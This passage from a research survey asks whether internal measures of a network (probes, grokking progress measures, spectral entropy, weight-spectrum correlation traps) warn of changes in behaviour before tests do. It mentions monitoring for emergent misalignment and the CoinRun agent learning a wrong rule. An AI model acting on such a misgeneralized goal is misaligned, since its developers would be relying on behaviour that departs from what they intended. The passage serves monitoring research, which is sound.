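Even a real lead may be of little use if an ordinary test could have given the same notice. A developer could test the CoinRun agent at every checkpoint on a few levels with the coin moved, which would expose the wrong rule as soon as it affected behaviour, without a probe. Suppose a probe gives a warning at step 600, accuracy on a set of edited questions falls at step 700, and accuracy on the standard test falls at step 1,000. The probe leads the standard test by 400 steps but the edited questions by only 100. If checkpoints are 100 steps apart, the actual lead over the edited questions could be close to zero.

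*Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* compares its monitor with signals that take less compute. One of these, training loss, missed 47.0% of the checkpoints above the misbehaviour threshold, while the monitor missed 1.8%. But all the signals it was compared with came from the activations, the weights or the loss, so the comparison doesn't show whether a small, well-chosen set of questions would have done as well.

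A better held-out test requires someone to guess first what the model might be getting wrong. Langosco and colleagues, for example, knew to move the coin. An internal measure would be most valuable where nobody has made the right guess, but it is also hardest to validate there.

### Do the warning signs of tipping points carry over?

Ecologists and climate scientists have looked for warnings that don't require such a guess. Imagine a ball in a bowl that is slowly becoming shallower. After each knock the ball takes longer to roll back, until the bowl is flat and the ball rolls away. This lengthening recovery is called critical slowing down, and it changes a series of measurements in two ways. Each reading becomes more like the one before (higher autocorrelation), and the readings spread more widely because the effects of successive knocks add up (higher variance). If each reading keeps a fraction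 a of the previous deviation and adds a random knock with variance s², the variance of the readings settles at s²/(1 − a²). As a rises from 0.5 to 0.9, this variance rises from 1.3s² to 5.3s².

The method has worked in some cases. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*, a review, describes an experiment in which researchers gradually increased the pressure from predatory fish in a Wisconsin lake and saw variance and autocorrelation rise as the food web approached its shift.

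Its record as a forecasting tool is much weaker. In *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions*, Boettiger and Hastings (2012) fitted models of a stable and a deteriorating system to three data sets and simulated both. With false alarms held at 5%, rising variance detected 25% of the crashes for one data set and about 5% for the other two, which is no better than chance. Comparing the two fitted models directly detected between 34% and 100%, but this method requires assuming what kind of collapse to expect.

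Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues (2026), in *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*, tested the indicators on ten beehives, five of which collapsed under a mite infestation. Using daily temperatures, the AUROC was 0.32 for variance and 0.48 for autocorrelation, where 0.5 is guessing. The simplest alternative, a fall in average temperature, again did best, at 0.57, though ten hives are too few for precise figures. In the team's simulations, the indicators became reliable only after about 1,600 days of data, which is far too long for a beekeeper to wait.

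False alarms and misses are both well documented. *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis* (Jäger and Füllsack, 2019) identifies classes of systems that always show the signals but never tip. *Catastrophic Collapse Can Occur without Early Warning* (Boerlijst, Oudman and de Roos, 2013) describes simple ecological models that collapse without warning from the usual indicators. *A recent tipping point in the Arctic sea-ice cover* (2012) reports that the indicators gave no consistent warning before a suspected shift in the ice in 2007 and rose abruptly afterwards.

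Whether these signals could work for neural networks depends on why a network changes suddenly. The theory covers systems that a slowly changing condition brings to a tipping point. *In-context learning to predict critical transitions in dynamical systems* (2026) distinguishes this from tipping caused by random shocks and from tipping caused by conditions that change too fast for the system to follow. Researchers disagree about which of these explains grokking. *Grokking at the Edge of Linear Separability* (2024) finds critical slowing down in a simple classifier and conjectures that grokking elsewhere has a similar cause. *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) argues that the randomness of training eventually pushes the network out of a poor but stable state. If that is right, we shouldn't expect rising variance to help, because *No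 early warning signals for stochastic transitions* (2013) argues that purely random transitions give no such warning.

There is little direct evidence from training, and it is not encouraging. *Phase transition in large language models and the criticality of natural languages* (2024) looked for slowing down in the text that partly trained models generate, rather than in the training process itself. The slowing appeared around training step 100, at the same stage as the transition and not before it. *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) tested signals based on the geometry of training. Some of them changed before grokking, but even in combination the signals could not predict which tasks would grok.

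## Does grokking show that inner change comes before test results?

Warning signs borrowed from ecology are meant to work even when researchers don't know what is about to change. In most research on grokking, by contrast, researchers first work out what a network eventually learns, then look for early traces of it. Grokking suits this approach because test scores barely move for a long stretch of training while the weights keep changing. If a mechanism is forming during that stretch, a measure of the mechanism should improve before the scores do.

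Alethea Power and colleagues first described grokking in 2022. They trained small transformers (the kind of network behind most language models) to fill in tables of arithmetic operations after seeing some of the entries. Accuracy on the remaining entries stayed low for a long time and then rose sharply.

### Hidden progress

The idea of a progress measure comes from *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022), which studied a puzzle called sparse parity. An input might be a list of 50 numbers, each 1 or −1, and the correct answer is the product of three of them. Nobody tells the network which three. Finding only two doesn't improve accuracy, because the product still depends on the third, so accuracy typically stays near 50% for most of training and then jumps.

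The network makes steady progress rather than searching at random until it gets lucky. If the search were random, a few runs should succeed almost immediately, but none did in a million trials. Runs from the same starting weights also finished at similar times, even when they trained on different random examples. Barak and colleagues explain mathematically that, on average, the updates push slightly harder towards the relevant numbers than towards the others. This advantage builds up steadily but has almost no effect on loss or accuracy until late in training.

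In *Beyond Progress Measures*, Gu, Chen and colleagues (2025) define a progress measure as any function of a network's parameters and training step that reveals whether an event such as grokking has happened. This definition doesn't require the function to change before the event. Their own measure is the average distance between the network's internal representations of consecutive numbers. They report that it moves almost identically with test loss, so although it may help explain grokking, it wouldn't give a developer earlier warning than test loss.

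### How a small transformer learned to add

The most complete example comes from Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. For 100 and 50, the sum is 150 and the answer is 37. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon answered all of these correctly, but it needed about 10,000 epochs, or passes through the training data, to do nearly as well on the rest. Each epoch in this experiment was one training step.

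By examining the weights and activations, the researchers found that the network treats addition as rotation around a circle. It uses several rotation speeds, called frequencies. For a frequency k, let w = 2πk/113. The network then works as follows:

1. It converts the inputs a and b into the sines and cosines of the angles wa and wb.
2. It combines them to get the sine and cosine of w(a + b), using identities such as cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb).
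3. For each possible answer c, it computes cos(w(a + b − c)). This equals 1 when c is correct, because the angle is then a whole number of turns.
4. It adds up these values over five frequencies (k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and chooses the c with the highest total.

Using several frequencies makes the correct answer stand out. With only one frequency, the correct answer scores 1, but some wrong answer always scores 0.998. With all five weighted equally, the correct answer to 100 + 50 scores 5, while the neighbouring answer, 38, scores about −2.

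Deletion tests support this account. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the network's output greatly increased its loss, while removing everything except the five reduced the loss by 70%. So the researchers had identified the parts of the computation that produced correct answers and could look for them at earlier checkpoints.

They did so with two measures. Restricted loss is the network's loss when only the five key frequencies remain in its output, so it falls as the rotation method starts to work. Excluded loss is the loss on the training data after removing those frequencies. If the network has memorized its training examples, this removal does little harm, because memorized answers are spread across many frequencies. If the network relies on rotation, excluded loss rises. The two measures divide training into three phases:

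| Phase | Epochs | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0–1,400 | High | Falls | High |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Starts to fall | Rises | Flat |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Keeps falling | Levels off | Drops suddenly |

Training loss was also flat during circuit formation, so for 8,000 epochs neither the training curve nor the test curve showed the network switching from memorized answers to rotation. Test performance improved only during cleanup, when the network lost the memorized solution. Nanda and colleagues attribute this to weight decay, a setting that pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each step. Rotation solves the task with smaller weights than memorization, so weight decay pushes the network towards it. Without weight decay or a similar pressure, their networks did not grok.

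In this network, the inner change came first. But nobody could have used these two measures to predict the jump in test performance during the original run, because they rely on the five frequencies that the researchers took from the finished network. Nanda and colleagues also say they have no general way to tell in advance when the jump will come. Their measures show that the mechanism is forming, but there is no known level of either measure at which test performance must improve.

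### Detectors that do not need the finished solution

Other researchers have tried to forecast grokking without working out the algorithm first. In an early attempt, *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens*, Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues (2023) measured how strongly the training loss oscillated during the first 400 steps across many learning rates and levels of weight decay, then compared the pattern with accuracy after 10,000 steps. The two patterns looked similar, which suggested that 400 steps could be enough to guess whether a combination of settings would ever generalize, though not when. They also counted every run that generalized as grokking, even if it did so without a long delay, so their result is partly about which settings allow generalization at all.

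Golwala's detector measures how well the network's activations group inputs that share a correct answer. It divides the average squared distance between group centres by the average squared distance from each activation to its own group's centre. Suppose two inputs with answer A have activations of 1 and 3, and two with answer B have 2 and 4. The centres are 2 and 3, and the ratio is 1 ÷ 1 = 1. If the activations later become 1.5 and 2.5 for A and 5.5 and 6.5 for B, the centres are 2 and 6, and the ratio rises to 16 ÷ 0.25 = 64.

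Golwala compared this ratio with the weight norm (the overall size of the weights) and with a running average of the gradient, which is the direction in which training pushes the weights. Eight networks learned multiplication with remainders, each from a different random seed. Another learned to combine two reorderings of five objects, a task called permutation composition. Negative numbers mean the alarm came after grokking:

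| Signal | Mean lead over 8 seeds, in steps (standard deviation) | Lead in the permutation run, in steps |
|---|---|---|
| Distance ratio | 950 (250) | 14,800 |
| Weight norm | −450 (200) | 12,600 |
| Gradient average | −1,862 (3,532) | 12,500 |

On multiplication, the ratio led in all eight runs, by between 500 and 1,300 steps. The weight norm always lagged, and the gradient signal was erratic, ranging from 2,300 steps early to 6,500 late. On permutations, all three signals led by more than 12,000 steps, but this result comes from a single run, and most of the lead probably reflects the long delay before the network grokked at step 20,200.

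The ratio also gave no early warning when training used more of the multiplication table. With 40% of the entries, the alarm came 500 steps after grokking, and with 50% it came at the same step as grokking. Golwala's explanation is that, with plenty of data, the representations reorganize at almost the same time as the network generalizes. The alarm rule is also partly responsible, because it compares the ratio with its value at step 3,000. These two runs grokked at steps 3,000 and 3,100, so the alarm had almost no chance to come before grokking.

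A bigger practical limit is that computing the ratio requires held-out examples with their correct answers. Anyone who has those can test the network on them directly and track test loss as well as accuracy. Golwala did not compare the ratio with test loss. The alarm also doesn't show how soon the network will reach high accuracy. In a separate set of five runs, accuracy 200 steps after the alarm ranged from 7% to 99%.

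*Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (Truong, Truong and colleagues, 2026) uses spectral entropy, which can be calculated without knowing the correct answers. It measures how evenly the variation in a network's activations is spread over different directions. It is 1 if all directions vary equally and 0 if all the variation lies along one. With four directions, for example, a split of 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% gives about 0.12.

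In ten runs on modular addition, entropy began to fall markedly an average of 1,020 steps before grokking, which came at step 14,360 on average. Truong and colleagues also propose a critical entropy of 0.609, but this is the average value at the moment of grokking. One run grokked at an entropy of 0.654. Since they describe entropy as falling steadily throughout, an alarm set at 0.609 would have gone off only after that run had grokked.

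They also fitted a formula that predicts the time remaining until grokking from the current entropy, and report an average warning of 12,370 steps. They measure the warning from the first point at which the prediction was within 20% of the true value, which nobody can identify until the network has grokked. Their interval for an individual forecast is about 6,000 steps either way, which is wide for an event that usually occurs around step 14,000.

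The results were weaker elsewhere. On permutation composition, the rule detected the fall before grokking in only five of ten runs. The researchers attribute this to the short delay before those networks grokked. In a simpler type of network, entropy fell from 0.76 to 0.15, but test accuracy stayed near zero for all 80,000 steps. A developer relying on entropy would have expected that network to generalize soon.

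To test whether the fall in entropy matters for grokking, Truong and colleagues blended 10% of another example's activations into each example's during training, which kept entropy from falling as usual. Grokking came 5,020 steps later on average. When they also held the weight norm to its normal course, the delay grew to 8,304 steps, so entropy is probably not just a by-product of the weight norm. But the researchers acknowledge that blending examples could also slow learning in other ways.

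Howe ran a harder test on 466 grokking runs, in which some changes to training moved the time of generalization by up to a factor of 100. On networks that classify handwritten digits, a forecaster combining several signals gave a median lead of 10,400 steps on new ordinary runs. Howe then tested it on runs with the weight norm held at levels where ordinary runs never generalize. The median lead from weight norm alone fell to zero, and the combined forecaster also failed because it used the norm to avoid false alarms. A probe that used only the content of the activations still led by 4,400 to 16,400 steps.

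On the arithmetic tasks, however, no forecaster could keep its false-alarm rate to 5%. Some networks that never generalized showed more apparent progress than successful networks did before they generalized. *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (2026) reports that another detector could also give high readings in runs that never grokked.

### A plateau where the standard measures stayed flat

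Even a researcher who knows the correct solution may get almost no warning. Lin and Wang (2026), in *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, trained networks on a task called parity matching. The network receives two whole numbers from 0 to 47 and must classify them as matching (both odd or both even) or not. In one typical run, a network fitted all its training examples by epoch 375 but reached 95% test accuracy only around epoch 9,600.

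The correct rule makes a checkerboard pattern over the grid of all possible pairs, so Lin and Wang calculated restricted loss by keeping only that pattern in the network's output. In the four runs where they did this, restricted loss stayed near the level of guessing for almost the whole plateau and began to fall only about 50 epochs before test loss did. They tested the network every 25 epochs, so the lead was about two measurements. Excluded loss rose only around the time of generalization, and the checkerboard pattern was nearly absent from the network's last hidden layer until then.

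Knowing the answer was therefore not enough to reproduce the long lead seen in modular addition. But Lin and Wang used weight-decay pulses to show that the network was still changing inside while the measures stayed flat. They copied the network at a point on the plateau, raised or lowered its weight decay by 1–5% for 500 epochs, then restored the normal setting and continued training. They compared when the copy and the original generalized. For one run, they repeated this from 331 starting points with ten pulse sizes each.

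Early in the plateau, the size and direction of a pulse in weight decay had no consistent relation to its effect. Around epoch 5,000 to 5,500, a pattern emerged in which larger increases made generalization happen sooner and larger decreases delayed it more. Test accuracy was still at chance and didn't reach 90% for about another 4,000 epochs. The weight norm stayed within about 4% of its starting value throughout the plateau, so a gradual change in the norm doesn't explain the shift. The same kind of pattern appeared before visible generalization on sparse parity and on a version of modular addition.

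The pulses also affected which solution the network reached. After an early pulse, the copy and the original often reached solutions separated by a barrier, where networks with weights in between had high test loss. After a later pulse, this barrier had nearly disappeared. Lin and Wang interpret this to mean that the choice of solution becomes more constrained long before test accuracy improves, while the timing of that improvement can still be changed. If the same holds when one of the available solutions is a wrong rule, training could settle on that rule well before tests reveal it. Their experiments can't show this, because they compared only solutions that had reached high test accuracy.

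These pulses are useful for studying training but can't give early warning. The researchers measured a pulse's effect by how much it changed when the copy generalized, so they had to keep training the copy until it did. The method doesn't work on a network that never generalizes. Lin and Wang also selected the parity-matching runs for having a long plateau followed by a sharp rise. Only 105 of 1,000 runs qualified, and they used the first 30. The results may not hold for networks that improve gradually or in several stages.

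The amount of inner change that comes before test results improve seems to vary by task. In *Two Speeds of Learning*, Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) measured how cleanly a network's activations separate inputs with different answers, using transformers and simpler networks trained on modular addition, permutation composition and sparse parity. Separation improved gradually in every case. On test inputs, between about 5% and 50% of the total improvement happened before test accuracy began to rise. A developer might have a large early change to detect at 50%, but at 5% a detector would have to distinguish a small change from ordinary fluctuations.

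### Does the same happen in language models?

Language models usually see most of their training text only once, and their skills develop at different times, so they rarely have a single plateau followed by a single jump. Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, looked for a local version of grokking in OLMoE, an open language model with 7 billion parameters. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which means each layer contains many small subnetworks, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them to process each token. An input's routing path is the sequence of experts it uses.

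Li and colleagues identified training texts on which the model's loss had already settled at a low level, then tracked the texts' routing paths through later checkpoints. Even though the loss had stopped falling, different texts came to use more similar paths, and each text's path became smoother from one layer to the next. Across mathematics, code, common sense and specialist questions, the two routing measures' correlations with test accuracy ranged from 0.92 to 0.99 in absolute value. Training loss had much weaker correlations with accuracy in mathematics and code. In the other two areas, it was higher when accuracy was higher, the opposite of what one would expect.

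Routing measures could be useful because they need no benchmark questions, and testing a partly trained language model on benchmarks usually requires fine-tuning it first. But the correlations don't show that routing changes before accuracy. They come from at most ten checkpoints, and Li and colleagues used only those after accuracy had begun its sustained rise. Two quantities that both change steadily will correlate strongly over so few points whether or not one predicts the other. For example, the numbers from 1 to 6 have a correlation of 0.98 with their squares.

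The evidence for local grokking has a similar weakness. Li and colleagues grouped benchmark questions by when the model began to answer them consistently, so each group's accuracy was bound to rise around that time. They then matched these groups to training texts on similar subjects. The delays they report may be real, but each rise is sharp partly because of how they grouped the questions.

Howe provides more direct evidence about the order for one simple skill, continuing a repeated sequence. The component that attends to the preceding token, which had been an early sign in Howe's small language models, also formed first in published checkpoints from three families of larger models. In OLMo 2, the component was already well above Howe's threshold after 1 billion tokens of training, when the model still could not continue a repeated sequence. At 21 billion tokens, the model could. The skill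 never appeared before the component in any of the three families. But published checkpoints are often far apart, so the true lead in OLMo 2 could be much shorter than 20 billion tokens.

### From forming to eroding

In the successful cases, something useful was forming inside the network while its test score was still poor. The early-warning hypothesis concerns the opposite situation, where the score looks good but the reasoning behind it is getting worse. Being able to detect the first kind of change doesn't imply being able to detect the second. A researcher studying grokking can compare each checkpoint with a known good solution, whereas reasoning might deteriorate in many different ways.

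Chou and colleagues describe two cases in which a network's representations got worse, and neither gave early warning of a fall in test accuracy. One is a well-known example of grokking on handwritten digits, which uses unusually large starting weights and only 1,000 of the 60,000 available images. The representations deteriorated during the long period before test accuracy rose. This was a sign of a poor training method, as final accuracy was only about 80%, while a standard older method reaches nearly 98% on the same task. In the other case, the researchers deliberately mislabelled some of the training data, and representations worsened at the same time as test accuracy fell.

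A closer parallel to misgeneralization would be a network that gradually forms a mechanism for the wrong rule. The mechanism could well form before it shows in the network's behaviour, just as rotation formed before test accuracy rose. The CoinRun agent must have developed some internal way of deciding to move right, and that may have begun to form before its behaviour was consistent. But a general detector of forming mechanisms would probably respond to good and bad rules alike. Golwala's ratio, for instance, groups inputs by their correct answers, so if both rules give those answers on all the available examples, the ratio can rise whichever rule the network is learning.

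Truong and colleagues' simpler network shows that a general measure can miss this difference. Its entropy fell even further than a successful transformer's, so its activations were highly concentrated, but this didn't help it with new sums. A second measure, which tracked how closely the activations matched the sines and cosines of the known solution, did distinguish it from the transformers. This measure rose to about 0.6 in the transformers by the time they grokked, but never got much above 0.05 in the failed network. The researchers could use it only because others had already worked out what a good solution looks like.

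For a wrong rule, the equivalent measure would be based on the mechanism that carries it out. Someone would first have to suspect the rule, train a network that follows it, and find the mechanism inside. A developer who has already identified a good mechanism would have the easier task of checking whether it weakens as training continues. Researchers could test this on small networks, because some of them grok and later lose the ability to generalize.

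## Can the weights show that generalization is about to be lost?

Some networks that grok later lose the ability to generalize if training continues for long enough. Their test accuracy falls while their training accuracy stays perfect. Prakash and Martin call this anti-grokking in *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026), and argue that two quantities calculated from the weights alone reveal it. A change in either quantity before test accuracy fell would support the early-warning hypothesis.

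### What happens in the collapse

The main experiment uses much the same handwritten-digit setup that Chou and colleagues studied. Prakash and Martin trained the network without weight decay for 10 million steps. It fitted its training images within about 100,000 steps and reached its best test accuracy at about 1 million, but by the end test accuracy had dropped to about 50%. Guessing among ten digits would give 10%, so this was not the return to chance that they describe. On modular addition, average test accuracy fell from 97% to 68%, where guessing would give less than 1%. Both networks had lost much, but not all, of their ability to generalize.

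A later paper, *Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory* (Prakash and Martin, 2026), adds an eight-layer language model trained on invented facts. The model had to combine pairs of facts, much as someone told that Ann's mother is Beth and that Beth works at a bank could conclude that Ann's mother works at a bank. It learned to do this for new combinations, then became substantially worse at it.

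After the digit network collapsed, they also gave it random noise with the same average brightness and contrast as real images, and it classified nearly all of the noise as a 5. Its answers had come to depend heavily on the overall strength of the input rather than the shape of the digit, yet it still classified every training image correctly. This pattern resembles misgeneralization.

### Counting correlation traps

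The weights between two layers form a table of numbers, or matrix. From this matrix one can calculate a set of eigenvalues, which measure how strongly the layer responds to different patterns in its input. The full set is called the spectrum. Mathematicians know what spectrum to expect from a large matrix of independent random numbers. It follows the Marchenko–Pastur distribution, which has a sharp upper edge. For a matrix with N rows and M columns (N at least as large as M), whose entries have variance σ²:

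upper edge = σ² × (1 + √(M/N))²

Prakash and Martin use this edge as follows:

1. They take the weight matrix of one layer at a checkpoint.
2. They shuffle its entries at random, which destroys their arrangement but keeps their values.
3. They calculate the spectrum of the shuffled matrix and fit the Marchenko–Pastur distribution to it.
4. They count the eigenvalues that exceed the upper edge by more than the random fluctuation expected for a matrix of that size. Each of these is a correlation trap.

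For a layer with 200 rows, 200 columns and a variance of 1, the edge is at 4. Shuffling removes the learned arrangement of the weights, so if the shuffled matrix has an eigenvalue of 50, the values themselves must be unusual. One weight about 28 times the typical size would be enough to create a trap in this layer, though Prakash and Martin more often found several fairly large weights acting together. A shift in the average weight away from zero can also create a trap.

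The digit network had no traps at 100,000 or 1 million steps. At 10 million steps, it averaged 7.5 traps in its first layer and one in its second. The modular-addition network had none before or during grokking and averaged 4.9 per layer after the collapse.

Since traps come from unusual weight values, a developer might do just as well by looking for very large weights directly. Prakash and Martin object that any cutoff would be arbitrary and depend on the network's size and design. This concern is reasonable, but a direct comparison of the two methods would be more convincing.

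### Fitting the exponent alpha

The second signal uses the unshuffled matrix. In a trained network, a few eigenvalues are usually much larger than the rest, and their density often falls roughly as a power law, in proportion to λ^(−α), where λ is the eigenvalue. Doubling λ makes the density 16 times lower if α is 4 but only four times lower if α is 2, so very large eigenvalues are more common when α is smaller.

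Prakash and Martin calculate alpha with WeightWatcher, an open-source tool. It chooses the point λ_min where the tail of large eigenvalues begins, by looking for the best fit, and then applies the standard estimate for the n eigenvalues in the tail:

α = 1 + n ÷ [ln(λ₁/λ_min) + … + ln(λₙ/λ_min)]

Suppose the tail consists of the eigenvalues 1, 2, 4 and 8. Their natural logarithms add up to 4.16, so α is 1 + 4/4.16, or 1.96. If the tail starts at 2 instead, only three eigenvalues remain and α rises to 2.44. Real tails contain more eigenvalues, but the choice of starting point still affects α.

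According to the theory behind the tool, a layer with an alpha above 5 or 6 has learned little, 2 is ideal, and anything below 2 indicates overfitting. These are the values for the digit network without weight decay:

| | About 100,000 steps (before grokking) | About 1 million steps (best test accuracy) | About 10 million steps (after collapse) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First layer | 5.0 | 3.6 | 0.9 |
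| Second layer | 2.9 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| Average | 4.0 | 2.9 | 1.1 |

Alpha clearly separates the three stages, but its value in the middle stage fits the theory poorly. Prakash and Martin write that average alpha is about 2 at peak generalization, but they measured 2.9, with a standard deviation of 0.2. They acknowledge that the layers reach 2 only later, after traps have appeared and test accuracy has declined. In this network, alpha therefore reached its supposedly ideal value on the way into the collapse.

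On modular addition, average alpha at peak accuracy was 2.02, as the theory predicts. But four of the eight layers were below 2, so a developer who treated that as a sign of overfitting would have stopped training a network with 97% test accuracy. After the collapse, average alpha rose to 3.9, close to its value of 4.1 before grokking, and every layer's listed average was above 3, so a threshold of 2 would have missed the collapse. Prakash and Martin warn that alpha may be unreliable here, because the power law seems to extend across the whole spectrum and the traps distort the fit. Their later paper relies on traps instead.

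### Did either signal come first?

Prakash and Martin are inconsistent about whether alpha falls below 2 before generalization collapses. They write that the fall "foreshadows" the collapse, and they call alpha an early warning. But elsewhere in the same paper they place the fall just after the large drop in test accuracy, and a figure caption describes the two as coinciding. In the first version of the work, *Grokking and Generalization Collapse* (2025), they wrote that the fall both precedes and coincides with the drop. Their most specific account is that many traps appeared at the onset of the collapse and average alpha went below 2 a little later, which would mean that alpha signalled the collapse only after it had begun.

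The best evidence that traps came first is a single spectrum from the digit network's second layer, which contains one very large trap and is labelled as coming right before the collapse. But this checkpoint comes from after step 1 million, by which time test accuracy had already peaked. The first version also lists one trap in each layer at peak accuracy, which would have been an advance warning. However, another table in that version lists none for the first layer at the same stage, and both 2026 papers list none for either layer. The tabulated checkpoints are from steps 100,000, 1 million and 10 million, so they show only that the traps appeared sometime in the last nine million steps.

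In the language model, traps appeared around the time that test loss reached its minimum, so tracking test loss would have given about as much warning. None of the three papers gives a lead time in steps. There is little evidence that the trap count predicts a collapse, but it may be a good way to detect one that has already begun. That would be useful to someone who has downloaded a model's weights but has no suitable test data.

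Because the solution to modular addition is known, researchers can check more directly whether the rotation mechanism weakens. Prakash and Martin measured how much of the variation in the network's input weights lay at the frequencies it used for rotation. Their figures add up to 28% at a checkpoint before grokking, 89% at one with perfect test accuracy, and 12% at one where accuracy had fallen to 60%. At the last of these, the outputs still favoured the correct answer when averaged over all pairs of numbers, so the network had not completely lost the ability to add. Three checkpoints can't show whether the share of variation at these frequencies fell before accuracy did, but the same calculation on the checkpoints in between could.

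### Measures that missed the collapse

Prakash and Martin compared their signals on the digit network with four others, including three progress measures that Satvik Golechha had proposed for grokking:

- The weight norm kept rising throughout training without weight decay, so it did not separate good generalization from collapse.
- Activation sparsity, the share of activations below a chosen threshold, also kept rising. It had a slight dip near peak accuracy, but the same dip appeared in a run with weight decay where accuracy barely fell.
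- Absolute weight entropy, which describes how weight sizes are spread, fell sharply during the collapse. Golechha had suggested that a sharp fall was a sign of generalization, so this measure pointed the wrong way.
- Approximate local circuit complexity, which measures how much the outputs change when 10% of the weights are set to zero, stayed low until some noise at the end. A low value is also supposed to accompany good generalization.

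The case against the weight norm is weaker than the others. In a variation with rescaled weights, the norm averaged 17.5 before grokking, 16.8 during it and 27.6 during the collapse. A developer might have noticed the collapse there from the norm alone.

### How far do the results carry over?

A small amount of weight decay greatly reduced the collapse. The digit network's test accuracy slipped slightly and then stayed near its peak, but WeightWatcher still found two traps in the first layer and one in the second. A developer who stopped training when the first trap appeared would have abandoned a network that still worked well.

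The severe collapse may therefore depend on an unusual way of training. *The Slingshot Mechanism* (2022) describes repeated bursts of instability late in training in networks trained with adaptive optimizers, which adjust the step size for each weight, and without explicit regularization such as weight decay. The digit experiment also used an adaptive optimizer without weight decay, so similar instability might have contributed to the collapse. However, the bursts in the earlier work often improved generalization.

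A trap is not necessarily harmful either. When Prakash and Martin replaced individual traps with random vectors, most replacements either had little effect or reduced test accuracy further. Some traps evidently contain part of what the network has learned, so the number of traps doesn't measure the damage. To find out which traps matter, Prakash and Martin fed random inputs to the network before and after replacing each one, and measured how much the outputs changed. Within a network, larger output changes went with larger changes in test accuracy. But they call a trap harmful if removing it changes accuracy in either direction, so the label doesn't mean removing the trap would help.

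Prakash and Martin also found many traps in gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, two language models that OpenAI released in 2025. The traps could be a sign of hidden overfitting, or they could be common in large models that work well. They say the counts do not establish harm. Grokking may also be a poor guide to such models. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) points out that test curves closely follow training curves in typical large-scale training.

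Martin created WeightWatcher and co-wrote the theory that Prakash and Martin use to interpret its results. This makes independent replication more important, and there seems to be none yet for anti-grokking. The two signals, traps and alpha, also don't fully corroborate each other. *SETOL* (2025), which sets out the theory, notes that traps can distort the spectrum and sometimes produce spurious values of alpha.

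The closest outside test has mixed results. Preen and Smith (2026), in *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density*, trained 44 networks on images and 44 on tabular data. A measure that combines alpha with the size of the eigenvalues had a correlation of −0.22 with test accuracy on images and 0.44 on tabular data, so it did not consistently predict generalization. Alpha was better at identifying networks that revealed which records they had trained on, with an AUROC of about 0.75 for both kinds of data. That fits the idea that alpha reflects memorization. But Preen and Smith compared different networks at the end of training, so their results can't show whether alpha predicts a collapse within one run.

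### Ungrokking has a different cause

A network can also lose a general solution when its training data changes. In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) trained networks on all 12,769 modular-addition examples until they generalized perfectly, then continued training them on subsets of 390 to 1,494 examples. With a small enough subset, test accuracy fell to nearly zero while training accuracy stayed perfect, an effect they call ungrokking.

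Varma and colleagues start from the same pressure towards small weights that Nanda and colleagues described. The general solution needs the same weights however many examples there are, while memorization needs larger weights as examples are added. Suppose the general solution needs weights with a total size of 100, and memorization needs 0.1 per example. The totals are equal at 1,000 examples, and below that number weight decay pushes the network towards memorization. Varma and colleagues correctly predicted that accuracy would drop sharply around some critical dataset size, and that the strength of weight decay would not affect the final accuracy.

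Anti-grokking happens on the original training data, and in the digit experiment it was worst without weight decay, so this theory doesn't explain it. Ungrokking is also easier to foresee, because a developer who knew the critical size could predict it before the extra training began, without monitoring the weights. But the critical size is hard to know exactly, because it varies with the network's starting weights. Networks that had already generalized kept about 70% accuracy when trained further on 800 to 1,000 examples, whereas one trained from scratch needed about 2,000 to reach the same level.

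## Can accuracy rise while answers depend less on the reasoning?

In anti-grokking and ungrokking, test accuracy falls, so anyone with a suitable test set can see the damage. Damage is harder to detect in the experiment by Jin and colleagues, where language models became less responsive to edited puzzles while their accuracy on the original puzzles kept rising.

### Moving the reasoning out of the text

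COCONUT is a staged curriculum for training latent reasoning, which takes place in a model's hidden states (its internal activations) instead of in text. Jin and colleagues applied it to GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters. For the first five epochs, GPT-2 learned to write out every step. The researchers then removed one more written step from the training examples every five epochs, starting at the beginning of the chain. In place of the missing text, the model received its last hidden state as its next input. From epoch 31, it had six of these latent steps, enough to cover the longest puzzles, and no written reasoning remained.

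The table tracks GPT-2's results on the 405 pairs of original and edited graph puzzles. Counterfactual responsiveness is the share of solved original puzzles that the model also solves after the edit.

| Epoch | Latent steps | Accuracy on originals | Puzzles solved in both versions | Counterfactual responsiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 53.8% | 172 | 78.9% |
| 11 | 2 | 72.8% | 205 | 69.5% |
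| 15 | 2 | 79.5% | 220 | 68.3% |
| 16 | 3 | 83.7% | 128 | 37.8% |
| 20 | 3 | 90.6% | 104 | 28.3% |
| 48 | 6 | 96.5% | 65 | 16.6% |

Between epochs 11 and 20, accuracy rose by about 18 percentage points and responsiveness fell by about 41. Newly solved puzzles can't explain the fall, because the number solved in both versions also dropped by half. About 31 points of the fall came in a single epoch, immediately after the third written step disappeared. In two other runs with different random seeds, responsiveness fell by 45 and 39 points at the same stage.

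The model's decline on edited puzzles was limited to edits that changed the correct answer. When an edit left the answer unchanged, accuracy rose from 79% at epoch 15 to 97% at epoch 48. On the same 345 puzzles with edits that changed the answer, it fell from 63% to 21%, and in most of these failures the model kept giving the old answer.

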